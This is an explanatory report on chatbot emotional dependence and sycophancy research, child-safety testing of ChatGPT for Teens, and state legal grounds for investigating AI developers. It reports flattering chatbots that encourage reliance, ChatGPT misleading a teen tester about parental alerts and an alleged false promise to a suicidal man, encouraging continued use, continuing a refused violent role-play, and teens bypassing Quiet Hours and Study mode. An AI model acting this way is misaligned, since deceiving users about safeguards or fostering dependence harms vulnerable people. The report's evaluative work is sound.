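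Even the claims about style have weaknesses. More than 60% of the people who enrolled are missing from the results, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't keep to the assigned version. If one version drove away more lonely people than another, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Adjusting for time spent creates another problem, because the version affected how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who used the engaging voice for 4.4 minutes a day was a fairly light user for that group, so they may not be the same kind of person as an average text user.

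### Sycophancy, conflict and reliance

Flattery has the strongest experimental evidence of any chatbot feature, although most of it concerns people's judgement and preferences rather than dependence in the clinical sense. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people in conflict with someone. In two experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns.

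Participants rated their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour on a seven-point scale. The endorsing replies lowered this willingness by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points in the real ones, a fall of about 10%. People who had discussed a real conflict with the endorsing chatbot also rated themselves about one point more "in the right". They trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human did not protect them from its influence.

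The effects on willingness to apologise may look larger than ordinary flattery would produce, because the comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved, and part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. In a real conflict, the participant may also have been right, which would make less willingness to apologise reasonable. The "dependence" in the title means trust and an intention to return, both measured just after a single exchange. Nobody checked whether participants returned or made peace with the other person.

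In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 US participants either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used none. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than in the neutral group. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, but did not spend less time with other people.

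Much of the fall in satisfaction seems to come from people comparing other humans with the chatbot. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points for them and only 0.13 for people who used the sycophantic one. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so flattery apparently doesn't need memory to make people feel understood. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

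Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a single-conversation study of 1,099 people in conflicts. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that the disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study contributed to the effects they found, though the results don't contradict each other because the two studies measured different things.

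### Does it make people lonelier?

If chatbots displace friendships, longer studies should eventually show it. One of the longest so far is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The study's length is a strength, but the researchers did not assign people to use Character.AI, and almost two-thirds of participants did not complete the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, which works only if their assumptions about who left are right. Character.AI is also a companion chatbot, and its users may want something from it that most ChatGPT users do not want from ChatGPT.

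Trials have generally found less harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. If the groups were equal, each had about 90 people, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction. In Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial, warm settings neither improved nor worsened emotional or social health compared with cold ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, a difference few individuals would notice.

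Users who report being less lonely can also be dependent on a chatbot. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research on users of companion chatbots that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. In a survey that measured only loneliness, these users would appear to have benefited.

The evidence from longer studies is therefore mixed. Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a few weeks probably doesn't make the average adult noticeably lonelier. The trials cannot rule out larger effects over years, or among the small group who use chatbots most intensely, and the Character.AI study is a reason to keep looking for such effects.

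### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which prompted further protests.

These reactions are good evidence that some people were attached to GPT-4o in particular, because they could still talk to ChatGPT at any hour, but a newer model with a different manner did not console them. The attachment also lasted well beyond the sycophantic update of April 2025.

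The protests can't show how many people felt this way, because users who didn't mind had little reason to post. Some of those who complained may have missed a writing style or a familiar way of working. Grief also doesn't prove that the relationship was harmful, since people grieve for pets and for friends who were good for them. To learn whether GPT-4o had helped or harmed these users, researchers would have needed to measure their health and social lives before it disappeared and again some months later.

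More systematic evidence predates the withdrawal or concerns other products. In Phang and colleagues' November 2024 survey, ChatGPT users reported some sensitivity to changes in its voice or personality, and the heaviest voice users reported slightly more distress. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study in which Replika users described intense loss after the company changed or ended their chatbot relationships.

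Kirk and colleagues observed a milder version of such a parting. At the end of their four-week trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as among people in a parallel trial who had talked to a model only once. The researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials, so the longer contact may not explain the whole difference. Some of the goodbyes must have been politeness, but the participants who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness when conversations ended (65.6 on the 100-point scale, against 35.9 for the rest).

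Retiring a model can therefore cause distress even when the developer has good safety reasons. Advance notice might reduce the distress, though none of these studies tested this.

### Is it an addiction?

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction without a drug, such as compulsive gambling. They list the usual features: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, the person needs more of it, loses control over it and feels something like withdrawal without it, and the rest of their life suffers.

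They illustrate the argument with a patient, a 30-year-old software developer who had turned to a chatbot about problems in her marriage. Over several months her use grew to hours a day, often late at night, and she spoke less to her husband. She came to believe that he was secretly writing the chatbot's replies, and developed paranoid psychosis. Her symptoms subsided over some weeks with antipsychotic medication, restored sleep, psychotherapy and less use of the chatbot. She had also been caring for a sick toddler and was under pressure to return to a demanding job, so the case can't establish that the chatbot caused her illness, but it shows why a doctor might want to ask about chatbot use, as doctors do about alcohol.

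Some users describe their own chatbot use as an addiction. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one of them called r/ChatbotAddiction. They classified 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependence or displaced relationships, and 153 as about relapse, recovery or support. Repeatedly trying and failing to stop suggests more than enthusiasm. But people join r/ChatbotAddiction because they already think they have a problem, so the posts can't show how common the problem is.

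The main objection to the addiction label is that it treats ordinary use as an illness. People also think often about good friends and absorbing hobbies, turn to them when anxious and miss them when they're gone. People use the word "addicted" loosely, too. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones. A diagnosis could shame people who get real comfort from a chatbot, and could encourage doctors to treat the habit rather than the underlying loneliness or depression. It may also focus attention on the user's self-control when the developer's design deserves more scrutiny.

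Kirk and colleagues found some evidence both for and against comparing emotional dependence on chatbots to addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because those people came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. Warm models made the pattern more common, adding about one case for every 23 people. But those figures imply that roughly a fifth of people who used the cold models also fitted the pattern, which is far too many to be ill. The warmest model also produced less attachment than the moderate one, whereas a stronger dose of an addictive drug usually produces more dependence. The researchers think displacement may describe their findings better, meaning that the chatbot takes time from healthier activities but doesn't directly damage users' health.

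Treuer and Incze accept that many people benefit from chatbots, and that loneliness or early psychosis may lead to heavy use rather than result from it. These concessions bring the two positions closer together. The addiction framework is useful for the small group who have lost control of their use and are losing sleep, work or relationships because of it, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everyone with a high questionnaire score.

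## Minors, age checks and parental controls

The largest trials of emotional dependence enrolled only adults, but many children use the same chatbots. Developers commonly set a minimum age of 13 and give users under 18 a more restricted version. The restricted version protects teenagers only if the developer knows their age or guesses it correctly.

### How many minors use chatbots

American children often start using chatbots before they turn 13. The newest national figures come from a representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, described in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing and research lab run by Common Sense Media. The survey found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Among teenagers, 47% used AI at least weekly.

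Other surveys have found higher figures. In March 2026, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds said they had used a chatbot, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), compared with just under half in the October report. The later October figure probably doesn't mean that use fell, because that survey's questions were about AI in children's free time, which may have led some to leave out homework. The JED Foundation, a mental-health advocacy group, found that 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

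Estimates of emotional use vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of US teenagers had received emotional support from a chatbot. In the March survey, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. In the JED survey, nearly two-thirds of students used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. One 15-year-old told NPR that before a chemistry test he had kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would fit the JED description but might not say he had received emotional support.

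Students who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at JED, said the data can't show whether AI use contributed to these problems or resulted from them.

Children often don't tell adults about bad experiences with chatbots. In the March survey, 17% of the children who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult about the most recent time it happened.

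### How a teenager is meant to get the safer version

ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission, which OpenAI does not verify at sign-up. Google offers a version of Gemini for children under 13, while Anthropic's 2025 terms limited Claude to adults.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued, and began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. For a teenager who opens a ChatGPT account, the system should now work as follows:

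1. The user states an age. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen version.
2. Software estimates the user's age from the account's behaviour, and can move someone who claimed to be an adult into the teen version.
3. ChatGPT restricts certain content by default.
4. A parent and the teenager link their accounts, if both agree.
5. The parent receives an alert if OpenAI identifies a serious concern about the teenager's safety.

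According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals used to predict age include how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person discusses. No single signal is strong evidence of age, since someone who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon could be a pupil, a parent or a teacher. Predictions can change as the software gathers more information.

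The default restrictions cover graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. A teenager can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content, but a parent with a linked account may be able to. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 gets the same version as a 13-year-old.

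A parent or teenager can invite the other to link their ChatGPT accounts, and either can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, ChatGPT notifies the parent. While the accounts are linked, the parent can schedule Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and can turn off features such as memory, voice and image generation. The parent can't read the teenager's conversations.

ChatGPT's alerts to parents cover self-harm, disordered eating and account closures over conversations about violence. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that trained reviewers examine the first two kinds of concern before an alert goes out. As with Trusted Contact, the alert gives the type of concern but none of the conversation, so the parent must work out what happened and how urgent it is. An alert could also make things worse for a teenager whose parent is abusive.

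### Missed minors and misclassified adults

Age prediction can miss a minor, who then gets the adult version, or misclassify an adult, who then loses some features. As with crisis detection, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors. At a cautious setting, the software flags 90 of the minors and 135 of the 900 adults (15%). At a lenient setting, it flags 60 of the minors and 18 of the adults (2%). The cautious setting therefore protects 30 more minors and restricts 117 more adults.

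It is easier to correct the error of placing an adult in the teen version than that of placing a minor in the adult version. When a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age. A minor who has been given the adult version may prefer it and not report the mistake. Parents can't correct it for them, because only the teenager can complete the age check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

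This is a good argument for a cautious setting, and OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. But outsiders can't tell how cautious the age check is in practice without knowing how many minors it misses. In August 2026 Common Sense Media said OpenAI had not disclosed this, or how well it protects teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in.

Adults who want to leave the teen version have to give up some privacy. Depending on the country, Persona, an outside company, may ask for a live selfie, a photograph of a government identity document, or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits the damage a leak could do, but some people will still not want to send the images, especially if they use ChatGPT to discuss something they have told nobody else.

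Users who skip the identity check are still subject to age prediction, which uses information about their conversations and habits. They can stop it by verifying their age, but that option isn't available to everyone. Checking every user's identity would remove much of the guesswork, but it would require documents or selfies from more than a billion people to find the minors among them.

### What OpenAI promised in August 2026

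OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and interface features for ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI believes belong to teenagers, and it has no separate app or model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised "stronger built-in safety protections", new alerts about eating disorders and reminders to take breaks.

It also pointed to stricter rules for ChatGPT's behaviour with users under 18. The chatbot is meant to avoid romantic talk with them, never present itself as conscious or as having feelings, and not encourage them to depend on it emotionally. Teenagers could still choose a warmer, more enthusiastic style. This seems hard to reconcile with the rule on dependence, since warmer models increased attachment among adults in Kirk and colleagues' study.

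Much of the launch concerned schoolwork. Study mode guides students through problems with hints and questions, and homework reminders direct them to it when they seem to want a finished answer. Study Hours lets a teenager or parent choose times when new chats start in Study mode.

Some features were not ready at launch. The alerts about eating disorders began on September 10, and some other features appeared more than four weeks after the August announcement. Parents who read it could have relied on protections that did not yet exist.

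### The before-and-after test

The most detailed independent evidence on these protections is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which Common Sense Media published in October 2026. The institute tested ChatGPT's teenage accounts between July 13 and August 17, then repeated the same prompts between August 25 and September 28 on accounts it had confirmed were in the new mode. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period.

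Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
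| Points to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Includes at least one of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Uses urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The institute mainly criticized ChatGPT for missing more than one in four warranted crisis referrals after the launch (it made 74% of them, as the fourth row shows). The test did not count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a referral, although many definitions would, and ChatGPT gave that advice in 94% of its replies. Most of the teenagers in the missed cases would therefore have received some encouragement to seek help, but those with no adult they could trust would not have been given a hotline or professional to contact.

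The overall fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies out of 201 and could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, with the drop concentrated in a few subjects. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 64% to 32% for psychosis. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share with any of the three resources stayed at 88%. For substance use, the share that named a hotline rose from 4% to 58%.

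The institute requires at least 95% on its Red Lines, which are harms that can be extreme or irreversible. After the launch, ChatGPT fell short on three of the five: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect an impaired sense of reality, as in psychosis or mania. The other two were sexual exploitation and access to dangerous substances. Crisis referrals were already below the threshold before the launch, so the new mode did not create that problem.

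ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Nearly every earlier reply to the 201 prompts had contained at least one, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, compared with only 13% of the new replies. The new replies were about half as long, which should help someone in distress, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

These changes may not all be due to ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two periods, and the institute acknowledges that its test can't separate the effect of such a change from that of the teen mode. The institute also did not measure how consistently its testers scored replies. The test is therefore better evidence of how ChatGPT treated these accounts in September than of what the teen mode changed.

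### The alerts that did not arrive

To find out what triggers a parental alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They posed as one of four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

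In the wider test, which lasted weeks, parents received four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch each arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant subject, so delivery may have become faster. The number of alerts does not establish a failure rate, because one alert might reasonably cover many messages. The two later alerts did not give the time of the conversation, which would make it harder for a parent to judge whether the danger had passed.

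OpenAI mainly objected that many of the new accounts had not finished linking. The company told the institute that alerts can't begin until about three hours after two accounts are linked, then updated its help page to mention the delay. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI argued that most of the testing might have finished before the controls became active.

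The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several of the longer-linked accounts had still produced no alerts. The institute did not report the number of these accounts or how long each conversation continued after the three hours passed. OpenAI's objection therefore explains some of the missing alerts, but probably not all.

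The delay also weakens the institute's conclusion that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes. The accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, so they would have finished linking long before. To tell whether the history or the linking delay explains which accounts produced alerts, testers would need to link new accounts, wait a day and then begin the crisis conversations.

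Even by OpenAI's description, a parent who links accounts on the evening they become worried gets no alerts for the first few hours. ChatGPT can also mislead teenagers about the alerts. On one linked account with alerts turned on, it told a tester that it would not contact their parents.

### Accounts registered to adults

The institute also tested what happens when a child lies about their age. Testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and behaved like young adolescents for seven days, entering about 1,000 prompts across more than 160 chats. They wrote about middle-school homework, puberty and needing their parents to drive them places. Some told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. Its replies acknowledged this, but none of the accounts moved into ChatGPT for Teens.

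In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responds that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a user's stated age, and that predicting age can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, it applies some added content protections, which are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

The seven-day test shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after telling ChatGPT their age, though it was too short to show that these accounts would never have switched. When a user clearly says they are a minor, OpenAI could apply the full teen protections until they verify their age. One such statement isn't proof, since adults write fiction, make jokes and share accounts with their children. Adults who had been joking would lose some features for a while, but that seems a minor drawback.

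### What worked, and what else fell short

ChatGPT was much better at refusing harmful requests than at referring teenagers to outside help. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. The clinicians who reviewed its replies considered much of the content sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. When a tester described symptoms of an eating disorder, ChatGPT told her the symptoms were physically dangerous and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a pediatrician.

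The institute ran 168 prompts about subjects such as friendship and feelings on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most of ChatGPT's replies were much the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely did so when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

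Some limits were easy to get around. ChatGPT responded to one violent role-play with a refusal and then continued the scene. Teenagers could avoid Quiet Hours, which blocked access, by changing the time zone on their device. During Study Hours, they could return to ordinary ChatGPT by deleting the "@study" label at the start of a message, and it then completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility was intentional. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Long sessions spread across several chats produced none.

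ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts thought none of them required one. This may help explain another of OpenAI's objections, made to Fried, that its own, larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the period. Both results could be correct, because the number of hotlines displayed can rise while ChatGPT becomes less likely to give one in the cases that most need it. OpenAI's figures would do little to resolve the disagreement unless they also showed which conversations led to a referral.

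### How far to trust the institute

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. A product that fails on one Red Line gets the lowest rating for child safety, however well it does elsewhere. The institute also worried that the new mode would give parents false confidence, and the states have made their own claims about OpenAI's marketing to families.

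Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the group discloses industry funding and states that it has complete editorial independence. It shared a draft with OpenAI and made factual corrections, but gave the company no say over the findings. The funding could have encouraged leniency, though the harsh rating makes that seem unlikely here. Common Sense Media also campaigns for state laws on children's AI safety, and evidence of failures helps that campaign.

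The institute published enough about its prompts, dates and scoring for readers to judge many of the results themselves. Its findings on crisis referrals, limits that are easy to get around, and friend-like language are fairly strong. Its conclusions about what triggers alerts and whether age prediction ever works need another test.

### Tests of other chatbots

No equally detailed test of another general-purpose chatbot with minors seems to be available. The broadest comparison, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The group worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and rated the use of such chatbots for teenagers' mental health an unacceptable risk. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but could not safely handle the full range of mental-health conditions. Harrison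 Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that the researchers sent thousands of messages from teenage test accounts and that the chatbots did much worse in longer conversations.

Common Sense Media has also given each product an overall rating. Its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page listed ratings for Gemini and Meta AI in May 2026 and for Claude and Grok in June. The table combines those ratings with the October result for ChatGPT.

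| Product | Risk rating for young users | Rating in force |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Moderate | June 2026 |
| Gemini with teen protections | High | May 2026 |
| Gemini for under-13s | High | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | Unacceptable | May 2026 |
| Grok | Unacceptable | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Unacceptable | October 2026 |

ChatGPT was rated "high" overall until October. The institute has since added tests of severe harms and longer crisis conversations, and it warns that the difference between the old and new results doesn't measure how the product changed. The ratings also don't reliably rank the products, because Claude or Gemini might receive a lower rating under the newer tests too, and developers have updated all of these chatbots since the earlier assessments.

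Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* concluded that products built for therapy are often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini, though those involving licensed professionals do better. In the institute's tests of mental-health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures like those in the ChatGPT test led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Doing the same for ChatGPT would be much harder, because it has far more users and most of them don't use it for mental-health care.

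## The legal grounds on which state officials can investigate a developer

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute could test ChatGPT's replies, but it couldn't make OpenAI reveal how many minors its age prediction misses. A state attorney general can demand such records if the inquiry is based on a law the office enforces. No single law covers all the harms described so far, so officials combine general consumer protection law with narrower rules on children's data, chatbots and charities.

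### How an inquiry proceeds

An inquiry usually starts with a resident's complaint or a public report, such as a lawsuit, a news article or a safety test. It may then go through these stages:

1. Officials gather public material, and may write to the company or meet its executives.
2. They issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that they can make before suing. Some states call it a civil investigative demand.
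3. The company hands over documents, often in batches and after negotiating over the scope. Officials review them and may question employees under oath.
4. Officials close the inquiry, settle or sue.

An investigation can take years, and officials may close it without telling the public. They can also move much faster. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into sexual images that people had made with xAI's Grok. Within days, he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop the images' creation and distribution (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Such a letter warns of legal action but, unlike a court order, isn't binding.

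In a settlement, the company typically promises changes without admitting that it broke the law. New York's version is called an assurance of discontinuance. If the company later breaks its promise, a court will presume that the company violated the underlying law unless the company can show otherwise.

### What an official must show to issue a subpoena

The rules vary by state. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and issue subpoenas while preparing the case. These subpoenas don't require a judge's prior approval or the probable cause that police need for a search warrant.

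A company that objects must first ask the attorney general to withdraw or narrow the subpoena. It can then ask a state court to quash (cancel) or modify the subpoena. The attorney general has to show legal authority and some factual basis for the inquiry, and a reasonable connection between the documents and the inquiry's subject. Under *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams*, a 1988 decision of New York's highest court, a judge should quash a subpoena only if it plainly can't uncover anything legitimate or if the documents are utterly irrelevant.

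Few companies can meet that test, so most negotiate over search terms, dates and deadlines instead. If a company refuses, the attorney general must ask a court to order compliance.

The threshold for a state investigation is low because officials often can't tell whether a company's conduct was illegal until they have seen its documents. For the same reason, a subpoena is very weak evidence that the company has done anything wrong.

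### Deceptive practices

A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choice. An attorney general generally has to prove three elements:

- The company made a claim to consumers or left out important information.
- The claim or omission was likely to mislead someone acting reasonably.
- It was material, meaning that it could affect whether or how people used the product.

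In New York and some other states, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that a company intended to mislead anyone or that a particular customer relied on its claim.

Specific promises are the easiest to test. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, some of the promised features were still weeks away. An official could ask whether a parent would reasonably have thought they were already working, which would depend on the exact wording and any disclosures beside it. Courts often treat vaguer claims, such as a company saying it cares about safety, as sales talk that no reasonable person would take as a factual promise.

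A chatbot can also make false claims about itself. One family alleges that ChatGPT did so when it told a suicidal man that it would report imminent suicide plans to the authorities. An official might argue that OpenAI is responsible for what ChatGPT tells customers about its safeguards. OpenAI could respond that it warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Courts have rarely ruled on this question.

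### Unfair practices

A practice can be unfair even if nobody was misled. Many states follow the federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Connecticut and Illinois use an older, looser test that also considers whether the practice offends public policy or is unethical or oppressive. New York's main consumer protection statute covered only deception until a 2026 amendment let the attorney general also pursue unfair and abusive practices.

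Suicide and psychosis are clearly substantial injuries, but it is harder to say whether users can avoid them. A developer can point out that anyone may close the app, but in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, even a user who understood sycophancy perfectly sometimes spiralled into delusion.

Whether the benefits of a practice outweigh its harm depends on how officials define the practice. The benefits of offering ChatGPT at all to more than a billion users would probably outweigh the harm, but the only benefit of releasing an update without testing it for sycophancy may be a faster launch. A careful complaint would therefore focus on a particular decision that the company could have made differently.

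### Children's privacy law

The main federal statute is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, usually called COPPA. It applies to online services directed to children under 13, and to other services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from such a child. These operators must tell parents what they collect, get verifiable parental consent before collecting it, and let parents have it deleted. State attorneys general can enforce COPPA in federal court, alongside the Federal Trade Commission.

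COPPA clearly covers Google's version of Gemini for children under 13. ChatGPT has a general audience and a minimum age of 13, so whether COPPA applies depends mainly on what OpenAI knows about a user's age. If an 11-year-old types her age into a chat and no employee reads it, it is unsettled whether OpenAI has actual knowledge of her age because its software processed the message. OpenAI's age prediction doesn't resolve this, because it estimates whether a user is under 18 rather than under 13.

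State laws can protect older children. New York's Child Data Protection Act restricts what companies may do with the data of anyone under 18, if they know the user is a minor or aim the service mainly at minors. In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general (2025) also cited Maryland's children's code, which requires companies to assess how their products affect children, and a Vermont law that imposes a duty of care towards children. The Vermont law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so they couldn't yet have acted on it.

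### Product safety and public nuisance

Under product liability law in many states, a product's design is defective if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o in Moore and colleagues' tests, which shows that a safer chatbot is possible, but not that OpenAI could have built one in 2024. Some defendants also argue that software isn't legally a product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims against the maker of Character.AI to go ahead, but other courts may disagree. Injured people and their families bring most product liability cases, while attorneys general more often use the same facts to show that a practice was unfair.

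A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. States have sued tobacco, opioid and e-cigarette companies on this ground. It appeals to officials because a court can order the company to pay to repair the damage, for instance by funding treatment.

The weakness of a public nuisance claim is that most chatbot harms happen to individual users in private. A state would have to show that many such injuries together harm the public, for example through a rise in psychiatric emergencies, and nobody has shown such a rise. Some courts have also resisted extending nuisance law to products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson on that ground.

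### Laws written for chatbots

California's SB 243, a 2025 statute, regulates companion chatbots. Operators can't let a chatbot talk to users unless they have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), operators must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material.

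SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT. The law defines a companion chatbot by whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT has memory and a warm manner, and some users consider it a friend. The exemption for productivity tools applies only to bots that people use for nothing else. One argument against coverage is that the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and friendship, which ChatGPT is not. But the statute's definition carries more legal weight than a committee's summary, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

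Under SB 243, people who have suffered an injury can sue. The bill doesn't create a special power for the attorney general, but California's general business law lets the state sue over almost any unlawful business practice, including a breach of SB 243.

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

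New York's law is less certain to cover ChatGPT. It applies only to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct reply, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool for making progress and solving problems, which supports an exemption. Internal documents about emotional engagement could undermine that argument if they showed that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to form relationships.

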